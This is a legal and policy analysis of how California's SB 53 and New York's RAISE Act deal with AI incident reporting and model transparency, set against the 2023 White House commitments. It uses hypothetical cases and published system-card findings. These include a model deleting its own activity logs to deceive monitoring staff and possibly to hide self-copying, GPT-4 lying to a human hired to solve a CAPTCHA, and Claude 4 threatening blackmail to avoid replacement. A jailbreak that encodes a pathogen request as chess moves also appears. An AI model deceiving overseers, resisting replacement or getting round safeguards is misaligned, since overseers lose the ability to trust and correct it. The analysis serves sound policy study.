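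The entry on catastrophic risk is hard to apply when an attack does much less harm than it could have. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands but kills three people. Three deaths are far below the scale of a catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that no such risk materialised. The state could answer that the risk did materialise and cause harm, and that courts must construe the act liberally. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only foreseeable risks, so a developer could argue that a disaster nobody expected was not on the list.

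Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before any harm has occurred. The act exempts deception during a test only if the test was designed to elicit it, so faking activity logs during a test of a model's hacking skills could still be reportable. The deception must also be aimed at the developer, so deceiving only a customer does not count. The act has no test exemption for other kinds of incident, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the reporting rules as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

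An earlier draft of the bill would have covered more near misses. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late changes made to meet opponents' concerns included narrowing some categories to events that "actually result in harm". This fits poorly with the legislature's stated reasons for wanting reports. In its findings, the legislature referred to "ongoing and emerging risks" and to responding when "advanced capabilities emerge", which is close to the pledge's phrase "dangerous or emergent capabilities". Yet no category of reportable incident requires a report simply because a model has gained a dangerous ability.

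There are practical reasons to require harm before an incident must be reported. An injury is easier to recognise than a worrying ability, and an emergency office that received every security alert from every developer might miss the serious ones. After an OES official said that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, an OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a law meant to provide evidence about rare disasters needs information from before they happen. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says that California still has to ensure the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

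### What a developer must report, and when

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours, the period New York later chose.

The act does not explain what a developer must know before the 15 days begin. If a thief copies a model's weights in March and someone uses the model to injure a person in September, the critical safety incident does not occur until September. The 15 days arguably start only when the developer learns of the injury and its connection to the theft. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to look for such connections. However, a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the developer must then do what it described.

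A report needs only four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened;
- whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, quotes trade groups that objected to the fixed 15-day deadline because a company may not know all the facts by then. The objection is weak because the report is so short, and a developer may amend it after learning more. The larger problem is that amending is optional, so a developer could send one accurate paragraph and never tell OES how the incident happened or what it changed afterwards. The act gives OES no express power to ask for those details.

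If a developer finds that an incident on the list creates an immediate danger of death or serious injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be OES. The 15-day duty is "subject to" this rule, so it is somewhat unclear whether a developer that has told the police must also report to OES, and a cautious developer would do both.

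The 24-hour rule has an odd gap because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that a terrorist group had stolen its weights and planned to use them in an attack the next day, the theft would not yet qualify because nobody had been hurt. Read literally, the act would not require a warning. The legislature probably did not intend this, and a court might interpret the act differently to avoid it. The developer would also have strong reasons apart from the act to call the police.

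### Where the information goes

Developers and members of the public file their reports through an online portal. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a link to it. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. The Assembly floor analysis estimated that Cal OES's work under the bill might cost in the low millions of dollars a year.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

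OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Companies were central to the information sharing pledged in 2023, but SB 53 does not include other developers among the recipients, so it gives the state no way to forward a report to a company whose models may have the same fault.

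From 1 January 2027, OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few frontier developers, OES may have to omit a lot of detail to keep the report anonymous. If it reviews only one incident in a year, it could hardly describe a model that faked its monitoring records without letting informed readers guess whose model it was. Reporting only the number of incidents would protect the company, but other developers would learn nothing from it.

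### Three incidents at an imaginary developer

To see the effect of these rules, suppose three things happen at Alder, the imaginary large developer whose framework promised outside tests for biological weapons risks.

A contractor copies the weights of Alder's best unreleased model and sells them to a criminal gang. Nobody is hurt, and Alder discovers the theft a week later.

The theft fits the "emerging risks and threats" that companies could discuss in the pledge's forum. Alder could have explained how the contractor got past its controls, so that other companies could look for the same weakness, and it could have warned the government. It could also have kept quiet without breaking its promise.

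SB 53 requires no report, because the theft has not led to death or injury. That remains true if the gang uses the model to steal $200 million from banks. If the gang then attacks a hospital's computers and this causes a patient's death, the theft becomes reportable. But the gang runs the model on its own machines, so Alder may never learn that its model was involved. Even if Alder finds out, the report will arrive after the best chance to prevent harm has passed. Alder would have to tell the authorities sooner only if another law required it or if it had committed to do so in its own framework.

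**A deployed model deceives its developer's monitoring staff.** Alder's customers use its model to write software. No one has been hurt, but an engineer finds that the model has been deleting entries from its activity log, so that Alder's monitoring staff see only harmless work.

This was clearly a "dangerous or emergent" capability under the pledge. Alder could have described the behaviour to other developers so that they could search their own logs for it, but again it had no duty to do so.

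Under SB 53, Alder may well have to report the incident within 15 days, because the model deceived its developer in ordinary use rather than in a test designed to elicit deception. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the act does not specify what the risk should be compared with. If the model was hiding attempts to copy itself to an outside server, the case for reporting is strong. If it was hiding that it had skipped some tedious software tests, Alder could argue that the behaviour was dishonest but not catastrophic. The state might answer that a model able to defeat monitoring for a trivial reason could also do so for a serious one.

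Alder makes this judgement first, and if it decides the risk did not increase enough, OES may never hear of the event. Still, the statute is considerably stronger than the pledge here, because Alder has to make a decision that the Attorney General can later challenge, and as a large developer it can face a penalty for getting it wrong.

A researcher discovers a new way around the safeguards on Alder's model. If she writes her request as a series of chess moves, the model gives detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. She tells Alder, and there is no sign that anyone has misused the trick.

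The White House pledge names "attempts to circumvent safeguards" in both its heading and its body. Sharing these attempts is useful because a trick that works on one company's model may work on a competitor's. SB 53 does not require companies to report such a trick, because the act's entry on deception concerns a model that deceives its developer, and here a person deceived the model. Even if someone used the trick to poison one person, the event would probably not be reportable, because it would be far below the scale of a catastrophic risk and the model would have obeyed its user.

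Requiring developers to report every such trick to OES would make little sense, because users constantly find new ones and the office cannot repair a model. Other developers, however, can use the information to fix their own models. The trade groups' letter quotes the California Report's advice to report specific vulnerabilities to "actors in the supply chain who are able to remediate them" before disclosing them more widely. SB 53 does not include this step, so such sharing still depends on voluntary arrangements such as the Frontier Model Forum.

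### The wider definition for employees

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, in California's Business and Professions Code for reporting and in the Labor Code for the whistleblower rules. The Labor Code definition also counts unauthorised access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". Under this definition, the copying of Alder's weights is a critical safety incident because it led to the gang's $200 million theft from banks. The Labor Code definition also covers foundation models generally, including those trained with too little computing power to be frontier models.

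The wider wording has little practical effect. The whistleblower rules use the term only to identify the employees they protect, who are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The wording makes it easier for someone who guards weights against ordinary commercial theft to qualify, but it does not expand what a developer must report to OES.

It also does not expand what an employee may disclose with protection. An Alder employee could not claim that the company broke the reporting rule by not reporting the $200 million theft, since that rule uses the narrower definition. Courts usually assume that a legislature acts deliberately when it includes words in one provision and omits them from another, so a judge would be unlikely to add property damage to the reporting rule. But the drafters may have narrowed one definition late in the session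 and overlooked the other.

The employee might still be protected, because the act also covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The theft of weights that could help a gang make a biological weapon might well qualify. The state could then learn from an employee about a theft that the company had no duty to report.

Trade groups argued that California law already protected whistleblowers and that this test was too subjective. But by their own description, the existing rules concern illegal acts, and SB 53 leaves it legal to conceal many dangerous events. A law that covered only people who report violations would have given the employee little protection.

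SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services (OES), so an employee who used the OES portal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The Attorney General's hotline is therefore the safer choice.

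Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, by posting a notice at work or sending one each year. They may not enforce a contract that prevents a protected disclosure. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a quick order to stop it, and one who wins can recover legal fees. These rules matter because employees may be the only people who know about an incident the company has decided not to report. In November 2026, California accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

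Employee reports are also exempt from the public records law, but starting in 2027 the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly summary of them. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they usually lack the information to explain why an event qualifies. For example, a hospital hit by a cyberattack would rarely know whether the attacker used stolen model weights, or whether the model exceeded the computing threshold.

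### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, such as when engineers let an unreleased model write and run code, whether or not an incident has occurred. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to OES in writing. The act does not require OES to approve the schedule.

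These summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to the pledge's idea of telling governments about dangerous capabilities. If an internal assessment found that a new model could carry out a major cyberattack on its own, the state could learn this from the summary before the model did any harm, and perhaps before its release. But the duty covers only assessments the developer has made. The developer's own framework determines how often it assesses internal use, and an assessment limited to catastrophic risk can leave out lesser dangers.

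An earlier version of the bill would have made information from these assessments public. Late amendments instead required developers to submit summaries to OES in confidence. The trade groups still called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the information. The act restricts access to the reports within OES and requires the office to protect them from intrusion.

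That secrecy may keep a warning in an internal-use summary from reaching anyone able to act on it. SB 53's provision for sharing reports with the governor, the federal government and other agencies covers incident and employee reports but does not mention internal-use summaries. OES's yearly report covers only incidents. Officials might find authority elsewhere to pass on an urgent warning, but SB 53 does not expressly provide it. The act also gives OES no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

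### Using a federal standard instead

SB 53 lets developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if OES has adopted a regulation designating the federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must have reporting requirements or standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The enacted text requires both conditions, although the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) presents them as alternatives.

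A developer that wants to use the federal document must declare this to OES. It then complies with California's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it follows the federal document, and failing to follow that document violates SB 53. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on any developer that chose to use it. The 2023 pledge would be poorly suited to this use even if the government reissued it as guidance, because it does not define incidents or set a reporting deadline.

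The federal document does not have to require reports to California. If the largest developers all switched to reporting only to federal officials, OES could lose most of the information for its yearly summary unless those officials shared it. Developers would still have to send OES their internal-use summaries, because that duty is in a different section of the act. If the federal standard later became too weak, OES would have to withdraw its approval, and California's own reporting rules would apply again.

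## Public reports on new models in SB 53

The 2023 commitments and SB 53 both use the term "transparency report" for the public document that accompanies a new model. This term is one of the few traces of the commitments in the act, though it may have come through the California Report, which also used it.

The reports have different purposes. In the White House text, the companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, while California's legislature wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced models. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records would therefore learn less from the report SB 53 requires than from the one the companies promised. But SB 53 gives a reader worried about biological weapons a firmer right to information about that risk, at least from a large developer.

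| Matter | 2023 pledge | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website and a way to contact it | Not mentioned | Every frontier developer |
| Release date, languages and types of output (such as text or images) | Not mentioned | Every frontier developer |
| Uses | Appropriate and inappropriate uses | Intended uses and general restrictions; every frontier developer |
| Limits on performance | Those that affect which uses are appropriate | Not required |
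| Fairness, bias and other risks to society | A discussion of the model's effects | Not required |
| Safety evaluations | Those conducted; dangerous capabilities only where disclosure is responsible | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results; large developers only |
| Adversarial testing | Results of tests of the model's fitness for deployment | Only as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment; large developers only |
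| Outside evaluators | Not mentioned | The extent of their involvement; large developers only |
| Safety procedures | Red-teaming and safety procedures | Other steps taken under the framework; large developers only |
| Deadline | None | Before or at deployment |
| Modified models | Not mentioned | Covered if the modification is substantial |

The seven basic items (the first three rows of the table) would fit on half a page, and some are nearly trivial. The website address, for example, is redundant in a report published on that website. The contact mechanism could be a web form, and the act does not require anyone to answer messages sent through it. A list of languages does not show whether the safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English. A developer with $400 million in revenue could comply by publishing these seven items, without mentioning that its model might help someone build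 a weapon.

SB 53's items on use come closest to the pledge, but they cover only the uses the developer intends and allows, while the pledge also covered what the model does badly. Suppose a model misreads one drug dose in 50. Under the pledge, the report should mention this weakness because it affects whether the model suits medical work. Under SB 53, the developer could say that the model is for general writing, prohibit medical use and leave out the error rate.

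### Which releases need a report

Under SB 53, a report published three weeks after a model's launch is late, regardless of its quality. Outsiders can easily check whether a report is late, because it must give the model's release date and they can note when it went online. The 2023 White House commitments set no deadline for publishing reports.

SB 53 also covers more releases than the pledge, which applied to significant public releases. In the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, so even selling access to a single bank requires a public report. The definition excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, so outside testers can work before launch without the developer having to publish a report. A developer might try to use this exclusion by calling a paid preview for 50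 companies an evaluation, but that label would be hard to defend if the companies were using the model for their daily work.

SB 53 also requires a report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but it does not define "substantially modified". Suppose a company spends three months retraining a model to find software flaws and releases it under the old name. A signatory of the 2023 commitments could argue that the model was not new and that the pledge did not apply, whereas SB 53 probably requires a report. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it sets its own threshold and must follow it. Smaller developers write no framework, so the threshold for them is unclear.

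It is also unclear whether SB 53 requires a new report when a developer gives a model a new ability without changing its weights, for instance by letting it operate a user's computer. The model can then do much more harm. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a system card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability", which would settle the question.

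SB 53 does not require a developer to update a report after release. If a company discovers a month later that its model is much more dangerous than the tests suggested, it does not have to publish a correction unless it releases a substantially modified version. It could not safely repeat its old assurance, because a statement it now knows to be wrong would be misleading. It is unclear whether leaving the old report online counts as repeating it. Anthropic's proposal would also reduce this problem, because it includes a separate risk report at least every six months.

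### Summaries instead of full results

The bill's July 2025 version would have required much more. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, a developer would have published the results of its risk assessments, including those by outside contractors, and the steps it took in response. It would also have disclosed:

- how much access outside assessors had before deployment, and for how long;
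- whether they were independent;
- any limits the developer placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and officials;
- if deploying the model would pose a catastrophic risk, why the developer decided to deploy it anyway.

The enacted text replaced all this with four summaries. A developer has to summarise only "the extent to which" outside evaluators were involved, so it might be enough to say that one laboratory tested the model for biological risks. Under the July text, readers would also have learned how long the laboratory had the model and about any agreement not to publish its findings.

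The duty to explain a risky deployment also disappeared, though part of it may survive indirectly. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the steps it took under its framework for the model. Those steps should include reviewing its assessments before deciding to deploy, but the company can report that the review took place without giving its reasons for deploying.

The trade groups that wanted further changes to the bill wrote that they appreciated the amendments on the level of detail. Their letter appears in the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee observed that existing model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. For example, a company that publishes 20 alarming test results may look worse than a rival that publishes none. SB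 53 makes large developers use the same four headings but does not specify how much they must write under each, so much of this variation can continue.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary large developer from earlier sections, tests a model on 200 tasks related to biological weapons. Its threshold is 120 successes, and the model achieves 119. Alder reports that it assessed the model for biological risk and that the model did not reach the threshold. This is true and probably counts as a summary of the assessment and its result. Calling the model "far below" the threshold would be misleading, so Alder could not do that. But Alder apparently has no duty to publish the number of successes, which an outsider would most want to know. The pledge was better on this point because it referred to the results of adversarial testing rather than summaries of them, though it said only that reports "should" include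 them.

### System cards and the best-practice clause

AI companies published model cards and system cards long before SB 53. A model card describes a trained model, and a system card usually also covers the safeguards around it. A developer can comply with SB 53's reporting duty by including the required information in one of these documents.

This rule affects only where the information may appear, so the developer must still publish all of it. A 200-page system card that does not mention the role of outside evaluators would not comply. The act applies the rule separately to the seven basic items and the four summaries, so a large developer could probably put the basic items on a web page and the summaries in a system card.

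One drawback is that a company need not mark which parts of a system card SB 53 requires. If the company misstates a biological risk, it may violate SB 53, but if it misstates the results of a bias test in the same card, the state would have to rely on other laws, such as those on consumer deception.

The committee's analysis shows how useful the voluntary parts can be. Two of its examples of models evading human oversight came from system cards that companies published before SB 53 became law. OpenAI's GPT-4 card described a test in which the model tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and claimed to have impaired vision when asked whether it was a bot. Anthropic's Claude 4 card described an experiment in which researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model indicated that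 it would blackmail the engineer.

SB 53 would not clearly have required either disclosure. Lying to one worker or blackmailing one engineer is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk, so the developer would have to report the result only if it had run the test as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment under its framework. Anthropic could well run such tests as part of that assessment, because its SB 53 framework covers sabotage by AI and loss of control. The pledge covers both tests more clearly, because it applied to adversarial testing without a minimum level of harm.

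Under the act, a developer is also "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. A developer faces no penalty for ignoring this clause. If every other large developer published its exact test scores, Alder could still publish a one-sentence summary, and the Attorney General could not legally hold Alder to its rivals' practice.

The clause's wording does not quite cover the parts of the pledge that SB 53 leaves out, such as fairness and bias. The legislature encouraged better versions of the disclosures "described in this subdivision", namely the seven basic items and the four summaries, none of which concern bias. The clause does encourage smaller developers to publish the risk summaries that only large developers must provide.

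### The documents for Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a system card, and published a summary table for the model on its Transparency Hub website. The table below sorts the main entries of that summary, on the assumption that the model exceeds SB 53's computing threshold and that the pledge covers every model better than those of July 2023.

| What Anthropic published | Required by SB 53 | Covered by the 2023 pledge |
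|---|---|---|
| Release date | Yes | No |
| Modalities | Yes, for output | No |
| Acceptable uses, with a reference to the company's usage policy | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the model, including its gains in software engineering | No | Yes, as a capability |
| Capability benchmarks, in section 8 of the system card | Only if they form part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Yes |
| Products and cloud services that offer the model | No | No |
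| Guidance for software developers | No | No |

The summary table alone would not be a sufficient transparency report. Anthropic's framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so the company must also summarise the assessments of Opus 4.7 it made under that framework. The pledge covered many of the same evaluations, but only the pledge would cover a discussion of bias.

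SB 53 requires the report to contain any generally applicable restrictions on use. Linking to Anthropic's usage policy probably satisfies this requirement in practice, but if Anthropic later changed the policy, readers of the report would no longer see which restrictions applied at launch.

System cards can also include information that neither SB 53 nor the pledge requires. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI companies on openness, gave Anthropic credit in its *Anthropic Transparency Report* for describing how it acquired the training data for Claude 4 in the model's 2025 card. The sources included public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, and conversations of users who had opted in. People whose writing might be in the data would surely want this information.

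### How much outsiders can check

A long system card can still provide little evidence. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined the card for two other Anthropic models and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or on settings that the company does not offer to customers, and others needed very large computing budgets. Simula noted that such practices are common across the industry.

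Most benchmark results fall outside SB 53, but the same difficulty affects the assessments it does cover. The July 2025 bill would have required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the enacted version does not. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and "disclose the evidence behind them". This overstates what the transparency report must disclose, since it has to summarise conclusions but need not include the data or methods behind them.

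A system card may also contain only part of what a company knows about a model. Anthropic wrote in its first Risk Report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that its system cards analyse "some dimensions" of risk. The Risk Report runs to more than 100 pages and considers the company's models together with its safeguards. SB 53 does not require developers to publish such a report, so one developer could publish one while another provides only a few paragraphs in a system card.

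Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, argues that the real test of SB 53 will be the value of the information these reports produce. By that standard, the act's most doubtful choice is to require summaries. Readers can compare developers' conclusions, but each developer measures its models against its own thresholds, so two companies may report only "below threshold" for very different models.

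### What a company may leave out

The pledge and SB 53 both allow companies to withhold dangerous information. The introduction to the 2023 White House text says that companies have a duty to publish the results of their safety assessments, and it lists no exceptions. But the pledge itself commits companies to publish dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company decides what is responsible to disclose, and it need not tell readers that anything is missing.

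SB 53 lets developers redact these reports on the same grounds as their frameworks, including public safety and trade secrets. The pledge allowed withholding only for dangerous capabilities, so SB 53 is looser in protecting trade secrets. But its procedure is much stricter, because developers must describe and justify each redaction.

The trade groups objected to having to justify redactions and preferred a rule that developers never have to disclose confidential information. Such a rule would have brought back the main weakness of the pledge, because readers could not have told whether a developer had withheld a worrying result or had none. The groups' own letter quotes the California Report's view that companies can publish general details about risks "without undermining security", and a summary seldom needs more than general details.

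But the reliance on summaries also makes the redaction rule less useful. Suppose Alder finds that its model can explain an unpublished way to make a toxin more stable. The pledge would let Alder leave out the whole evaluation, while SB 53 requires it to summarise the assessment and its result. If Alder writes a paragraph about the method and blacks it out, it must tell readers that it removed something and why. It doesn't have to explain anything if its summary never mentions the method, because then it has redacted nothing.

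The rule matters more when the result is sensitive. If the model crossed Alder's threshold for chemical weapons, a summary that omitted this would not comply. Alder would have to publish the result or redact it openly, and an open redaction in the chemical weapons section would itself alert readers.

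## New York's RAISE Act: from the June 2025 bill to the final text

New York has enacted the RAISE Act twice. The legislature passed the first version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June 2025 bill would have made developers test their models and keep dangerous ones off the market. The final act mostly copies SB 53, with a handful of changes.

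Many summaries still describe the June bill as the law. This was understandable in those published between December and March, because that was the text Hochul had signed. A summary that mentions a "safety and security protocol", "safety incidents" or fines of up to $30 million is describing the June bill. The act that will apply uses the terms "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident", and its highest fine is $3 million.

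### What the June 2025 bill required

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A well-funded start-up with few customers would therefore have had the full set of duties, although its low revenue keeps it in SB 53's lighter tier. The bill also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate it) if their computing power cost more than $5 million.

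The June 2025 bill's main terms, "critical harm" and "unreasonable risk", had appeared in California's failed SB 1047. The New York bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

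Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and carry it out, which included running the tests it described. The protocol had to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to examine whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model, and whether the model could evade control.

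This provision was closer to the red-teaming pledge than anything in SB 53, which lets developers choose how to assess their models. The usual way to find out whether people can misuse a model is to try misusing it. But the bill did not require outside testers, so it covered only half of the pledge.

Developers also had to keep records of their tests and results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Alder, the imaginary developer whose model succeeded on 119 of 200 tasks related to biological weapons, would have had to record that number, which SB 53 lets it leave out of its summary. But the bill gave third parties no right to see these records, so outsiders could have repeated the tests only if Alder chose to share the records.

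On model weights, the protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". The bill did not name the pledge's three measures (access limits, a programme to detect insider threats and a secure environment). Unlike SB 53, it set a minimum standard, though a loose one. It also covered every model within the developer's control, whereas the pledge and SB 53 cover only unreleased weights.

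The bill's definition of a safety incident was much wider than SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It covered any known case of critical harm, and four other kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of model weights, or unauthorised access to them;
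- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

The developer had to report any of these to the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division within 72 hours, even if no one was injured. The list covered many of the topics the companies had said in 2023 that their forum could discuss, including attempts to circumvent safeguards. For example, if a researcher got detailed help with a pathogen from Alder's model by writing her request as chess moves, Alder might well have had to report a critical failure of its controls. SB 53 does not require developers to report this kind of circumvention.

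The June bill's public reporting requirements were further from the 2023 commitments than SB 53's. The bill required developers to publish their protocols but not a report on each new model, so the public might not have learned what a model could do, which uses suited it or how it had performed in tests.

The bill's strictest rule, which had no counterpart in the pledges, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the developer's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate models or comply with the law. The bill left courts to decide how much risk was unreasonable. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation and sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one.

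### Whether the June bill required audits

The text the legislature passed does not require hiring an auditor, but some accounts of the bill include audits. A December 2025 law-firm article, Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, lists an annual independent audit among the main requirements. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* also lists third-party audits.

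These accounts may rely on an earlier version of the bill. The New York State Senate also published the first version, from March 2025, which required a protocol specific enough for the developer "or a third party to readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, as an auditor would need to do. The June text only required the protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act. The reference to a third party seems to be left over from the earlier wording, since a third party had nothing to comply with.

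### The signing and the replacement

Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025, about a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She objected in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved the bill on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments.

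New York changed the RAISE Act through a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill that she would otherwise veto or renegotiate, and the legislature changes it in its next session. The final text, published by the New York State Senate as bill S8828, repeals the whole article created by the June bill and replaces it with a new one.

The negotiations were partly about how closely to follow California. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as SB 53 does, and requiring a report only once they were certain it had happened. Lawmakers won back the 72-hour deadline and the rule that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report. They also got stronger wording on how companies must describe their safety plans.

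The June bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a reprint of an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the amendment passed the second chamber on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. On a literal count, New York's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk therefore seems to have been in force for about a week.

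The replacement removed that ban, along with the duties to test models, keep test records and put appropriate safeguards in place. It cut both maximum penalties by 90% and dropped the Attorney General's express power to seek a court order.

The final act also took several provisions from California's text. Developers must publish a report with each new model, and large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The June bill prohibited false statements only if a developer knowingly made them in a document the act required. The final act covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever they are made, unless they were honest and reasonable.

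An interviewee in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* said that the new framework emphasizes assessing and mitigating risk more than the old protocol did. This is true of the framework's list of topics, but the new text no longer requires a developer to keep the risk reasonable, only to describe and follow its own approach.

The 2023 pledges influenced this text indirectly, if at all. Hochul said in the official signing announcement, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework". The act's finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks is nearly identical to California's, and neither mentions the White House.

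### Where the final act departs from SB 53

The act has the same two tiers of developers as SB 53, the same computing power and revenue thresholds, and the same ten framework topics. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* slightly overstates the similarity by calling the required frameworks "identical", because New York requires more detail, but it correctly says that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way. Wiley's alert suggests that these definitions differ, because its version of New York's adds that a model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, those words are part of the definition of a critical safety incident, where they limit reports of a model deceiving its developer.

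The list of critical safety incidents also matches California's, so both of New York's definitions are narrower than the pledges in the same ways as California's. For example, they leave out cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help and most thefts of model weights. The table shows the main differences.

| Matter | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten |
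| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that "establish a reasonable belief" that one has |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the state has "agreed upon" |
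| Following a federal reporting standard instead | No copies to the state required | Copies to the state "concurrently" |
| Registration | None | No work on frontier models in New York without "a current disclosure statement" |
| Changes without a new law | A state department can only recommend new definitions | The state "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
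| Employees who raise concerns | Protected from retaliation | No provision |

### Describing safety plans "in detail"

The words "in detail" could restore more of what the companies promised about testing and security than any other change. Birch, the second imaginary developer, has a framework that reads, "We use third parties to test our models where appropriate." That sentence probably satisfies SB 53, but New York's Attorney General could object that it describes nothing in detail and that Birch has therefore failed to publish a compliant document.

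To fix this, Birch might have to explain which models it sends to outsiders, what it asks them to test and who decides when a test is appropriate. New York also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the Attorney General could then check Birch's conduct against those details. Birch might also have to explain how it protects model weights, because a promise of "appropriate security mitigations", the phrase OpenAI uses in its framework, seems too vague on its own.

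The act does not define "detail", however, and a company can write ten pages without committing itself to anything. Birch could explain at length why it uses no outside testers. That answer is slightly harder to defend under New York's word "handles" than under California's "approaches". California's legislative staff remarked that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess risks, but that remark does not bind a New York court. Still, "handles" is a weak basis for a duty to hire outside testers, particularly since the rewrite removed an explicit duty to test.

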